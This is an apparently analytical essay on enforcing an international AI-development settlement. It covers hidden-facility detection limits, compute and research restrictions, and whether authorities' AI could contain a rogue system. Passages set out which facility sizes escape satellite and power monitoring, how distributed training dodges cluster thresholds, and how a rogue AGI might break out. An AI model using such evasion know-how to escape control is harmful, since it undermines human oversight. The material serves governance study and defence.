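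Single cards are also improving. If the speed available at a given price keeps doubling every two years, as it did for AI chips between 2006 and 2021, a gaming card would match one H100 around 2030, about seven years after Byrnes's example, and sixteen H100s around 2037. Hardware progress may slow before then, and a fast processor still needs enough memory. But a limit fixed in H100-equivalents would eventually apply to an ordinary gaming computer.

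The settlement would then have to either raise the limit, which would give rogue developers more compute, or regulate equipment in millions of homes. Aarne and Petrie mention a milder option, a small tax on general-purpose use or fast networking. The tax would encourage manufacturers to sell restricted devices like today's games consoles, which make it hard to run arbitrary software. Independent programmers and researchers would pay more, and some owners would find ways around the restrictions.

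A settlement could instead cap the speed of new consumer chips, which would slow progress in games, film-making and home computing for everybody. Either measure would have to begin before the cards became dangerous. Aarne and Petrie expect a recall to be impractical once people own millions of unrestricted cards, and they doubt that limits on new sales would then do enough to justify the drawbacks.

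## How small a hidden facility could inspectors find?

If a settlement began today, the AI chips missing from its first count would be a more urgent problem than gaming computers. Inspectors would have to find the facilities running those chips, and how hard that is depends mostly on how large the facilities are.

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that enforcers must control any collection of chips large enough to break an agreement. Enforcers therefore have to stop monitored chips from doing forbidden work, make sure that new chips go only to monitored sites, and find the chips that are already hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten ask how far the compute threshold can fall before the available methods for each task stop working, and they conclude that the search for hidden chips fails first.

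### Why known chips are easier to control

A lower threshold doesn't make a chip harder to monitor if inspectors know where it is. They can install cameras, measure the site's power use and network traffic, and repeat part of a declared training run to check that it gives the declared result. If doubts remain, they can cut the power to the whole building. A lower threshold does raise the cost of monitoring, because more people own enough chips to break the rules.

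Scher and Thiergart are less confident that inspectors could tell permitted work from forbidden work when the owner is a government trying to deceive them. Repeating a declared run to check it, for example, requires a data centre that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes more optimistically that governments could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, including building and installing special hardware. Until then, Koopmanschap and Barten rely on being able to switch off the power as their guarantee. This works technically, but a government might refuse to switch off a facility that its economy depended on.

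The factory registry has the same advantage of starting from chips whose location is known. If it works, enforcers need to hunt for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. That hunt has received the least attention. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for international agreements and counted fifteen kinds of measure for controlling monitored chips, eleven for new chips and eight for finding hidden ones.

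### What satellites can see

Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a large data centre needs conspicuous cooling equipment. Epoch AI searches satellite images for this equipment, backup generators and electrical substations.

A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW). It would probably have a row of tall cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant, though the chips would fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that this much cooling is unusual for such a small building. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. But 3% of a million smaller buildings is still 30,000, so inspectors would need other evidence to decide which ones to visit.

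A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents draws about 1 MW, and air-cooled chillers are enough to cool it. These are long boxes on a roof or concrete pad, like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A facility with 100 H100-equivalents draws about 0.1 MW and fits inside a 12-metre container. It uses the kind of packaged air-conditioning unit found on 43% of American commercial buildings, and nothing visible from the outside distinguishes it.

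The main test of satellite detection used a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below, which drew 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. Four sites are too few to show exactly where detection fails. A program that finds half of all small sites would still miss all four one time in sixteen. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true limit could be well below 10 MW.

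False alarms matter as much as misses in a worldwide search. If a program wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary buildings, it would produce 10,000 false leads for every million it examined.

Public catalogues concentrate on much larger sites. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 75 sites in August 2026. Epoch AI often starts from news reports or building permits, which a secret project would try to avoid. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI acknowledging that some sites will be too obscure to find and that many data centres below 100 MW "could add up to significant levels of AI compute".

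### What electricity records and other sensors add

Most businesses use less electricity at night, while a data centre's demand barely changes, so an electricity company that shared its records could help inspectors find a hidden one. But many other sites have the same steady demand. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, which is probably an undercount. Smelters, paper mills and chip factories also run day and night, as do 137 known cryptocurrency mines in the United States, which average 75 MW each.

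Inspectors looking for a smaller facility would have many more sites to check. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres draw more than 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary American businesses use electricity on that scale. A team that visited ten sites a day could check 1,325 in less than five months, but 30,000 would take more than eight years.

Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites and can see a building from the side, but a government can close its airspace to them. Intercepting internet traffic reveals little because a training run's most distinctive traffic stays inside the facility. Sensors that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions must be near the target, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country.

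Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining methods, since a building that looks normal may still use an abnormal amount of power. Three independent methods that each had a 30% chance of finding a site would together have a 66% chance. Combining methods helps less with small sites, because they have less visible cooling, use less power and make less noise, which makes every method less likely to find them.

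### From 10,000 chips down to sixteen

The smallest facility that can be found reliably with public methods is 625 times the size of the sixteen-chip cluster that the MIRI draft exempts from registration. The table again assumes that chips achieve 40% of their rated speed.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Similar sites | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
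| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 data centres, plus heavy industry | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Ordinary air-cooled chillers | 1,325 to 30,000 data centres, plus hospitals and hotels | 1 month |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, plus millions of businesses | 10 months |
| 16 | 0.016 MW | Nothing distinctive | No estimate | 5 years |

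*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) equates 100 MW with the electricity use of about 80,000 households. At that rate, a sixteen-chip cluster uses about as much electricity as thirteen homes.

Inspectors therefore cannot enforce the draft's ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP by searching for buildings. A site with 1,000 chips could exceed that limit in a month, and satellites would probably miss the site. The sixteen-chip rule is still useful because it makes an unregistered cluster illegal whatever its use. An inspector who follows a sales record to fifty chips in a warehouse doesn't have to prove what the chips were computing.

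A higher compute limit is easier to enforce, at least for now. A facility with 10,000 chips would need eight years to perform 10^27 FLOP, the cap Aguirre gives as an example. But suppose a dangerous system takes 10^27 FLOP to build today, about four times what a site just too small for satellites to find could perform in two years. If the requirement fell by 10x a year, that site could build the system in a two-year run starting seven months from now. The wait before such a run could start would be 15 months at 3x a year, about 3.4 years at 1.5x, and about 28 years at 1.05x.

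Sensors that could find facilities a tenth as large would gain inspectors only about two years at 3x a year, and less than six at 1.5x. Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that research should concentrate on detection, because progress may be easier on the other two tasks.

They also stress that the 10,000-chip figure comes from one study based on public information. The study shows that a site of that size can be detected but doesn't establish the smallest detectable size, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. However, the figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide the facility. If the owner is trying to hide it, the researchers cannot rule out that a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents would go undetected, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. Few small actors could afford a site of that size anyway, but a hundred chips would cost only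 about $3 million.

Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips because secret data centres may be hard to detect, but they think a search might still find sites with more than 50,000 AI chips.

Supporters of Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China, are more optimistic. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the plan, estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The remaining 1.5% would be about 300,000 of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch's count. Rodriguez and Cox, in notes to a podcast episode about the plan, summarise its argument that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with open projects.

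That argument is reasonable if the worry is that a cheat will overtake everybody else. It is less reassuring if one forbidden system could cause a catastrophe, because then the cheat only has to build that system, even if it is years behind the leaders. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that members of the plan's own team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain about them.

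### What people and records can reveal

Employees, suppliers and neighbours may know what is inside a building that looks ordinary from outside. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective. Such programmes have strong precedents, and a witness can describe what the chips are doing as well as where they are.

The chance that somebody talks depends heavily on how many people know. If each of n people has an independent chance q of reporting the project in any year, the chance of at least one report within t years is:

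1 − (1 − q)^(n × t)

If q is 2%, a project with 100 people has a 98% chance of exposure within two years, while a project with five people has an 18% chance. The 2% is illustrative, and the chances of different people exposing a secret project are not independent, since its leader would choose them for their loyalty. But whistleblowers are a much better defence against a large covert programme than against an individual with a few helpers, especially if AI systems do most of the work. The authorities also have to act on reports, which the Japanese police failed to do when residents complained about the smell from Aum Shinrikyo's anthrax.

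Financial and trade records can expose missing chips even when no witness comes forward. Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI suggests that Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for smuggling, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had imported from Nvidia. Such a comparison reveals that chips are unaccounted for but may not show where they went. A discrepancy of sixteen chips might be a clerical error, so investigators would have little reason to look into it.

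Inspectors can follow up a lead with a challenge inspection, a visit to a site where they suspect a violation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) separates methods that a country can use with little or no access from those that require the suspected country's permission. Challenge inspections need permission, so a treaty has to secure it in advance. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could inspect sites at random or on suspicion.

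*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how inspectors, once inside, could check that a building matches its declared design and search places that supposedly contain no AI chips. Cameras and checks on equipment leaving the site would cover the time between visits.

Inspection powers are easiest to justify at data centres, whose owners can accept inspections as a condition of operating. To enforce a sixteen-chip limit, inspectors might have to enter offices, workshops and homes. Many countries would require a court's approval for that, and foreign inspectors would be especially unwelcome. In practice, inspectors could therefore miss larger facilities than the technical limits alone suggest.

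### Training spread over many sites

All these size limits are for training runs that happen in one place. Kryś and colleagues describe two alternatives. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates several distant facilities, as leading companies already do when one location cannot supply enough electricity. In decentralised training, many independent contributors lend their computers over the internet. By mid-2025, start-ups had trained models with about ten billion weights this way, though they performed worse than ordinary models of similar size.

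A decentralised training run that recruits volunteers is hard to keep secret, but it may also be hard to stop. Folding@home, a scientific computing project, drew on about 280,000 volunteers' graphics cards at its peak. If a training network of that kind had no central coordinator, closing any one site would not end the run. Kryś and colleagues note that no training network was fully decentralised when they wrote, although some developers were aiming for it.

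Spreading a training run over many small sites does not reduce the computation it needs. A rogue developer must still obtain at least as many chips, so chip tracking remains useful. Spreading the run out does weaken rules that apply only above a certain cluster size. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) found that training distributed this way could pass the draft agreement's thresholds at extra cost.

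In response, MIRI added a memory limit to the registration rule. Owners must now register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in sixteen H100s, even if its computing speed is below the original limit. MIRI estimates that with this change, a secret frontier-scale run would cost nearly twice as much and need five times as many sites.

MIRI's claim that the change closes the loophole is too strong. Doubling the cost gains less than eight months at 3x a year, and Scher and Thiergart argue that enforcement should aim to make violations several orders of magnitude more costly. The estimate also comes from a simulation that extrapolates published experiments to untested scales.

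The increase in the number of sites probably helps inspectors more than the increase in cost. MIRI expects a frontier-scale operation to need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and considers it highly unlikely that anyone could keep such a large network secret. That is convincing for today's largest runs. But if the compute requirement fell 3x a year and the number of sites fell with it, a run that needs 10,000 sites now would need about 40 in five years, few enough for a small group to look after without hiring anyone.

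## Could a settlement stop the algorithms from improving?

A fixed limit on chips or FLOP protects less each year as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues point out that if the compute needed for dangerous AI falls 3x a year, so does the size of the smallest cluster that monitors must find. A sixteen-chip limit would have to drop to one chip in about two and a half years to give the same protection. Inspectors may already miss a site with a thousand chips, so a settlement would also need a research restriction, a rule that bans or requires a license for research that would lower the compute requirement.

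Such a rule could delay a small actor for a long time. In the earlier example of a sixteen-chip cluster and a system that takes 10^27 FLOP today, slowing the fall in the compute required from 3x to 1.05x a year delays the run by about 150 years.

Algorithms could also improve suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress, and another invention like it might come with little warning. Approaches to AI other than today's large neural networks might also need far less computation, and a compute threshold would then hardly restrict them.

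*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) suggests that halting chip production might delay dangerous AI by decades even without limits on research, because the necessary hardware may not exist yet. That argument is much weaker after AGI, since the chips that trained the first AGI would already exist.

### What the MIRI agreement would forbid

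The MIRI draft restricts research that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or make violations harder to detect. The restrictions cover better methods for training general-purpose systems, and methods that spread a training run over many sites or evade the compute thresholds. They also cover advances in AI chip manufacturing and more efficient chip designs, partly because an efficient chip uses less electricity and is easier to hide. Research on a particular application, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, stays legal if it does not advance general abilities.

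A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member state, would decide which restricted research could continue under monitoring and which would be banned. It could move the boundary between the two as the field changed, for example to cover brain-inspired AI. Each government would also set up an agency to stay in touch with researchers whose work was near the boundary and punish violations. Anyone who made a forbidden discovery by accident would have a secure way to report it.

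Scher and colleagues defend restricting research as the only way to stop capabilities from rising under a fixed compute limit, though they concede that such restrictions are "normally a bad idea".

### How inspectors would look for forbidden research

The plan relies on few people being able to advance frontier AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research or now do closely related work, and would track where they are employed. Auditors would work inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories.

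Two large governments could interview 5,000 people without much difficulty. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and tens of millions may have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, so monitoring everyone who might contribute to better algorithms would be mass surveillance.

The draft therefore also relies on whistleblowers. It forbids retaliation against them or their families, lets them report anonymously, and voids any contract that would keep them quiet.

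*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could help. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective against secret projects. As a model for rewarding whistleblowers, he cites a US financial regulator that gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

For declared organisations, Scher favours software that reads research code and experiment logs and alerts an inspector only when something looks forbidden. Inspectors could also review the code for every training run on a monitored cluster. An unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research. A secret team could still test ideas on hidden chips, but it would risk exposure if it tried to use those ideas on the world's largest clusters.

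None of these checks would reliably reach a few people working in a secret data centre, which Scher regards as the hardest problem.

The threat of punishment might achieve more than the inspections. Scher informally estimates that criminal penalties, stigma and the loss of investment would cut the effort devoted to frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. He calls the estimate speculative, and it depends on people believing the authorities will enforce the law. He also warns that governments could use the same powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

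### How much computing power does research need?

If researchers needed large clusters to test new ideas, chip controls might slow algorithmic progress without a ban on research. Barnett (2025) examined this possibility in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He listed 36 pre-training innovations that contributed to two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. They include the transformer, methods for removing duplicate text, arithmetic with shorter numbers, and ways to split a training run across many chips.

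For each innovation, Barnett added up the computation used to train every model in the original paper. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips where the paper gave enough detail. Nine innovations used a negligible amount of computation. Most of these perform the same arithmetic more efficiently, so a researcher can test them without training a whole model.

He then counted how many innovations would have fitted under various caps. Limiting researchers to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100s, would have ruled out only about half of them. The table gives the counts for other caps. The hardware counts cover only the 23 innovations for which he could estimate chip speed.

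| Cap | Innovations that fit under it |
|---|---|
| 10^19 FLOP | 11 of 36 (31%) |
| 10^20 FLOP | 14 of 36 (39%) |
| 10^21 FLOP | 18 of 36 (50%) |
| 10^22 FLOP | 24 of 36 (67%) |
| 10^23 FLOP | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| 10^24 FLOP | 36 of 36 (100%) |
| 1 H100 | 6 of 23 (26%) |
| 8 H100s | 13 of 23 (57%) |
| 16 H100s | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| 100 H100s | 20 of 23 (87%) |

Two thirds of the innovations each used less than 10^22 FLOP across all their published experiments, so none of those training runs would have needed approval under the MIRI draft. Running at 40% of its rated speed, the sixteen-chip cluster would need less than two hours to match the computation used in the transformer experiments. It would need about two years for the innovation on the list that used the most computation, training a model to predict several pieces of text at once.

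Barnett concludes that only very tight caps would slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that governments would probably have to combine caps with other measures, such as laws.

His figures could understate what research requires, because published papers usually leave out failed experiments and many innovations need further tests before anyone can trust them in a large model. They could also overstate it, because researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to use them sparingly. Under a cap, those researchers could run smaller experiments and abandon unpromising ones sooner. The list omits post-training and whatever private laboratories have kept secret.

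Algorithmic research may become easier to control as it uses more computation. Among innovations that needed a significant amount, the total used per innovation grew about 2.5x a year. If that continued until 2028, the median innovation would use 10^24 FLOP and hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps near those levels might slow progress. However, some of the growth probably comes from researchers using larger clusters because they have them, in which case a cap would slow them less than the trend suggests.

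### Do small discoveries work in large models?

Even if a small team can test an idea, the test may not show whether it will work at a larger scale. In a guest article for Epoch AI, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) argues that the largest gains in the history of language models appeared only with large amounts of compute.

Josephson and his colleagues at the University of Chicago's XLab tested several innovations on a small version of GPT-2 with about 165 million weights. Three of these innovations help at any scale, and together they cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. One stabilises training, another helps the model track word order, and the third speeds up a central calculation. By comparison, Josephson credits the transformer with a gain of 10x to 50x at large scale. He estimates that innovations that depend on scale account for perhaps 99%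 of the total gain.

A team with few chips might dismiss such an innovation as useless. Multi-query attention reduces the memory a model needs. It showed little benefit when researchers tested it on small models in 2019, because those models were not short of memory, but it became important as models grew.

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. He notes that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though fewer projects now work at the largest scale. Josephson replies that a small experiment at a leading lab may use dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than an independent researcher has.

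The history of the transformer partly supports Davidson. Barnett estimates that its inventors used only 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on eight chips whose combined rated speed was less than a tenth of one H100's. The advantage that Gundlach and colleagues measured was also clear in tiny experiments. A small team could therefore discover such an idea, although it could not be sure how much the idea would help in a large run.

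Josephson's experiments are too small to settle the question. He tested only one size of model, so he relied on earlier papers to decide which innovations depend on scale. His argument is stronger evidence that chip controls would slow the search for large gains than that they would stop it. Discoveries that need little compute would continue unless a research restriction prevented them, and they are the hardest for inspectors to detect.

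### Could a society decline to do the research?

Optimists answer that algorithms improve only through research. If governments saw that a few more years of progress would make a dangerous system possible on an ordinary computer, they could stop the research and the production of faster chips before then. On this view, restraint could last a century or more without a surveillance state.

The authorities could leave most of computer science alone and step in when, for example, somebody tried to publish a method that made training twice as efficient. Stigma would keep most investors and talented researchers away, and optimists doubt that independent researchers would get far without industrial funding. New AI chips could also block unapproved code.

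For the sixteen-chip cluster and the 10^27 FLOP example, a century of protection requires algorithmic progress to stay below about 8% a year. That is close to the low estimate of 9% for a team with a fixed number of chips. The estimate is for a field in which anyone could do research, so a ban might slow progress further.

The claim can also be judged using Scher's estimate of the remaining effort. Suppose progress would otherwise be 3x a year and slows in proportion to the cut in effort. If a tenth of the effort remained, progress would fall to about 1.12x a year and the protection would last 71 years. If a hundredth remained, the protection would last about 700 years.

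But research may not slow in proportion, because large fields duplicate a lot of work and the people who remain may be unusually able or determined. If progress followed the square root of effort, efficiency would still improve 1.4x a year with a tenth of the effort, and the protection would last less than 23 years. These figures are illustrations, and no one has measured how a worldwide ban would affect the rate. They also assume smooth progress. One jump as large as the transformer's 7.2x would cut about 25 years from a century of protection.

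Stigma and regulation would probably discourage work on more efficient AI less than they have discouraged the search for cheaper nuclear weapon designs, though optimists often compare the two. Very few people want to improve a nuclear weapon in their spare time, but many would like to make AI more efficient, for profit or out of curiosity, and many would think the danger exaggerated. A theorist might also find a much better approach without a large investment.

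Stigma might also fade, as optimists accept. If it did, researchers would resume with less time left than before, because related sciences would have advanced.

### The born-secret precedent

American nuclear law shows that a government can restrict an idea before anyone has thought of it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 automatically restricted information about making atomic weapons and the material for them, unless officials decided it was safe to publish. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The rule covers discoveries by private citizens as well as government scientists.

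The best-known challenge to the born-secret doctrine came in 1979, when the American magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge temporarily blocked publication. About six months later, a newspaper printed similar information, so the government dropped the case as moot and the magazine published its article. The Supreme Court therefore never ruled on whether the doctrine violates the constitutional protection of free speech, and Scher and colleagues describe the question as unresolved.

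The case suggests that a court order can delay publication but no longer serves a purpose once somebody else has published. A similar leak could do more damage in AI. Someone who learns how a hydrogen bomb works still needs nuclear material, which is hard to make or buy. But a rogue developer who already has hidden chips could start using a better training method the day it appeared.

Nuclear controls also permit a lot of related research. Physicists can study lasers that might one day make uranium enrichment cheaper, and the authorities seem to intervene only when someone tries to develop the enrichment process itself. This supports the optimists' claim that a restriction can be narrow, but it also means most of the groundwork for a dangerous discovery could remain legal.

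Scher and colleagues mention other precedents. The United States treated many cryptographic techniques as munitions until 1996, but encryption is now in every smartphone, so the policy at best delayed its spread. The 1975 Asilomar conference is more encouraging. Biologists there agreed to voluntary guidelines that ruled out some especially dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms.

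### Published ideas and useful research

A ban cannot make people forget what they already know. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett classes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. Companies can keep new methods secret, but Scher notes that these secrets are often small pieces of knowledge and hard to protect. He suggests that public knowledge may be only several months behind the frontier.

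When a ban begins therefore matters a great deal. If progress were 3x a year before the ban and 8% a year after it, each year of delay would allow as much progress as about 14 years under the ban.

Useful research also overlaps with forbidden research. FlashAttention, one of the innovations on Barnett's list, performs a standard calculation faster and with less memory, which helps a model for drug discovery as much as a general-purpose one. The MIRI draft allows research on specific applications, but a training method developed for one application might work just as well for others, and its developers may not know that in advance.

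Scher proposes that high-risk researchers register their plans before starting and submit their results before publishing. He acknowledges that the later effects of research are inherently hard to predict, and that it might be hard to define which improvements in training data to forbid. A broad ban would slow medicine and science, while a narrow one would miss some dangerous discoveries. The reviewers would also accumulate forbidden methods, which a rogue developer would want to steal.

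### When AI systems do the research

Barnett expects restrictions on human researchers to be far less effective once AI systems can automate AI research, and Scher notes that a secret project would then need only chips.

Scher and colleagues judged that the AI systems of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of substantially advancing the development of superintelligence. They cited independent experts whose median forecasts for the arrival of automated AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033. In June 2026, Scher wrote that people were still important to AI research, but the leading companies were working to automate it and the balance was likely to shift substantially within several years. These are judgements by MIRI researchers and the experts they cite, rather than measurements of how much research AI systems already do.

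It is also unclear from public evidence how much a chip shortage would slow automated researchers. If most useful ideas take as little compute to test as those in the first half of Barnett's list, a hidden cluster could make steady progress. But if Josephson is right about the largest gains, the cluster would miss many of the discoveries that matter most.

A settlement could watch AI systems more closely than it watches people, because reading a model's output raises fewer legal and moral objections than reading a scientist's messages. Scher suggests using software to check the work on monitored chips for forbidden research. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* proposes that developers add a rule against helping with such research to the written specifications for their models' behavior. Someone who stole a model could retrain it to ignore that rule and run it on hidden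 chips.

Scher also considers preventing anyone from training a model that is good at AI research. For example, a settlement might cap computer code at 5% of a model's training data and require the model to score below a set limit on tests of research ability. Inspectors cannot yet establish the upper limit of what a model can do, so a low score would not prove the model safe. A more basic problem for a post-AGI settlement is that models capable of the research would already exist, so it would have to keep their weights from leaking for as long as the restriction was meant to last.

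## Could the settlement's own AI systems contain a rogue one?

If the controls fail and a rogue developer finishes a forbidden system, the authorities may still have their own AI systems, far more chips to run them on, and years of warning that such a system was coming. If those advantages are enough to contain it, inspectors can miss a few small clusters without disaster, but if they aren't, a single rogue system could be catastrophic.

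### A late and small opponent

By the earlier formula, an authority that trains with 10^27 FLOP is 3.4 to 7.1 years ahead of a hidden sixteen-chip cluster, depending on how fast the compute requirement falls. The authority can also run many more copies of its models. If one copy of a capable model needed eight chips, the hidden cluster could run two copies, while an authorised site with 100,000 chips could run 12,500.

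Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use their stronger models to build defences. But companies may not do so unless governments pay them, and some defences would need new legal powers. A program that protects a power grid might need access to sensitive networks and permission to act without waiting for human approval. Protecting people from manipulation by AI might mean monitoring their private messages.

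The rogue system might not stay small, either. If it could break into other computers, it would no longer depend on its original sixteen chips, and it could rent more with stolen money. The authorities' advantage is therefore greatest at the start, but they can use it only if they notice the breakout quickly.

### Can defenders copy the attacker's strategy?

In some two-player games an extra move can never hurt, and mathematicians can prove that the second player has no winning strategy. If there were one, the first player could make any move and then follow that strategy. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible.

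Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) applies a similar idea to unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with people's. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much flexible influence, which they could later use for whatever they want.

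If the assumption is true, an actor's starting share of the world's resources matters a great deal. A rogue developer with sixteen of the world's 20 million AI chips has less than a millionth of the hardware. If influence depended on hardware, the developer's share of influence would stay about that small as long as everyone else used their chips as well as it did.

Christiano meant this assumption as a premise for other arguments, not as an established fact. In the comments on his post, Wei Dai, who has long written about AI safety, replied that relying on it makes sense only if flexible influence would get people most of what they want and the assumption isn't too hard to make true. Otherwise, he argued, it would be better to stop unaligned AI from appearing, either by gaining an overwhelming advantage or by coordinating governments. A settlement takes the second approach.

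Dai also argued that an AI that respects its users' short-term wishes will repeat their mistakes, such as failing to understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano answered that users could give broad instructions, such as to acquire resources and keep the users in control of them, and that the AI would learn from an even smarter AI which resources matter. Dai thought this answer relied on a vague idea of what counts as a short-term wish, and the two did not settle the point in that exchange.

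A more basic problem for a settlement is that the assumption is about shares of influence, and an attacker needs only a small share to destroy something. An arsonist with a millionth of a city's wealth can burn down a building, and the owner gains nothing by copying him.

### Why defence may be harder

A defender has to protect every water supply, laboratory and power station, while an attacker can choose which one to attack. If the defences stopped 99.9% of attempts, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But a large attack usually takes several steps, and the defender only has to stop one of them. An attack with five steps, each with an even chance of failing, succeeds about 3% of the time.

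*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* recommends many overlapping defences for this reason. Safety engineers call this the Swiss cheese model, because every layer has holes but the holes rarely line up. The model could fail if winning in one field, such as biological weapons, is enough for an AI to take over, because strong defences in every other field would then be useless. The post calls this the single domain theorem. It is nearly true by definition, and the dispute is over whether any such field exists.

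Defensive AI would also have to obey the law. A security company's AI could protect its clients' computers but might have few legal options on anyone else's. A police system could act only after a crime and inside its own country, and an army's system could act abroad only at the risk of starting a war. A rogue system, by contrast, could hack into any server it could reach and use stolen money to hire people. Legal status also has advantages for the defender, including public trust and the cooperation of other authorities. A settlement could grant its defensive systems wider powers in advance, but a faction that gained control of those systems would gain those powers too.

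A system indifferent to human survival has options that no human defender has. It could release a disease, which would not infect machines, and its opponents could not respond in kind. A threat of retaliation might not deter it. It would still need electricity and spare parts, so until robots could supply these, a system that had the goal of continuing to run would have a reason to leave some people alive. But a developer who wanted only destruction might not care whether the system kept running.

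In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), Steven Byrnes expects well-behaved AGIs to fail against bad ones in many scenarios. Attack may be easier than defence, the defenders may lack resources, and people may not trust even a good AGI enough to let it do what is necessary. He doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. The remaining options he sees are extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building an AGI, or relying on friendly AGIs that people cannot correct.

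Byrnes's pessimism is most persuasive if many people can build an AGI. A settlement that kept the number of breakouts low could concentrate its resources on each one. But it would still have to trust its own systems. Pilz and colleagues point out that if advanced models are hard to control, they will also be hard to use for defence.

### Patching software: a case where defence can win

The balance between attack and defence can change as both sides invest more. A wall along half a border gives much less than half the protection of a complete wall, because an invader can walk around it. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) uses simple mathematical models to show that a similar effect can occur in ground invasions and cyberattacks.

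Their cyberattack model concerns zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker has found and the software's developers and users have not. The American and Israeli Stuxnet attack on an Iranian nuclear site used four of them. The expected number of zero days is:

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

N is the total number of flaws in the software. A and D are the attacker's and defender's effort, measured by how many flaws each can expect to find. The fraction on the right is the share of flaws the defender misses. The table gives results for software with 1,000 flaws.

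| Flaws the attacker finds | Flaws the defender finds | Expected zero days |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 90 |
| 500 | 500 | 250 |
| 900 | 900 | 90 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 900 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0 |

When both sides put in equal effort, more investment helps the attacker at first. The two sides search at random, so at low levels of investment they rarely find the same flaws. Once the defender has found more than half the flaws, further investment leaves the attacker fewer to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

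The rows with unequal effort matter more for a settlement. If a defender puts in a hundred times the attacker's effort but finds only 100 of the 1,000 flaws, there is still a 90% chance that the one flaw the attacker finds is one the defender missed. The defender therefore needs to find most of the flaws, not just put in more effort than the attacker. An authority with thousands of copies of a strong model might manage that, though human programmers have not.

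The model assumes that each side's discoveries are independent and that nobody adds new flaws during the search. Real software changes constantly, so the defender has to find flaws faster than programmers introduce them. Garfinkel and Dafoe write that if automated tools became that good, defence would seem to have a decisive advantage. They also note that highly optimised tools may tend to find the same flaws, which would help the defender. A rogue developer running an older or stolen copy of the authority's AI model might then find little that the authority had missed.

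Some evidence favors attackers. The security researcher Eric Rescorla has argued that an attacker is unlikely to have found any particular flaw that a defender finds, so fixing it does little good. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the most sophisticated study of the question supports him, though not conclusively. Their own model gives the same result at low levels of effort, with defensive searches starting to matter only once they become very thorough.

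After a flaw is found, somebody also has to install the fix. If 10,000 hospitals and power companies used a faulty program and 1% of them never updated it, 100 would stay exposed. The fix can also show an attacker where the flaw was. Old industrial equipment may be impossible to update without shutting it down. These delays depend on budgets and staff, so a better AI model would shorten them less than it would shorten the search for flaws.

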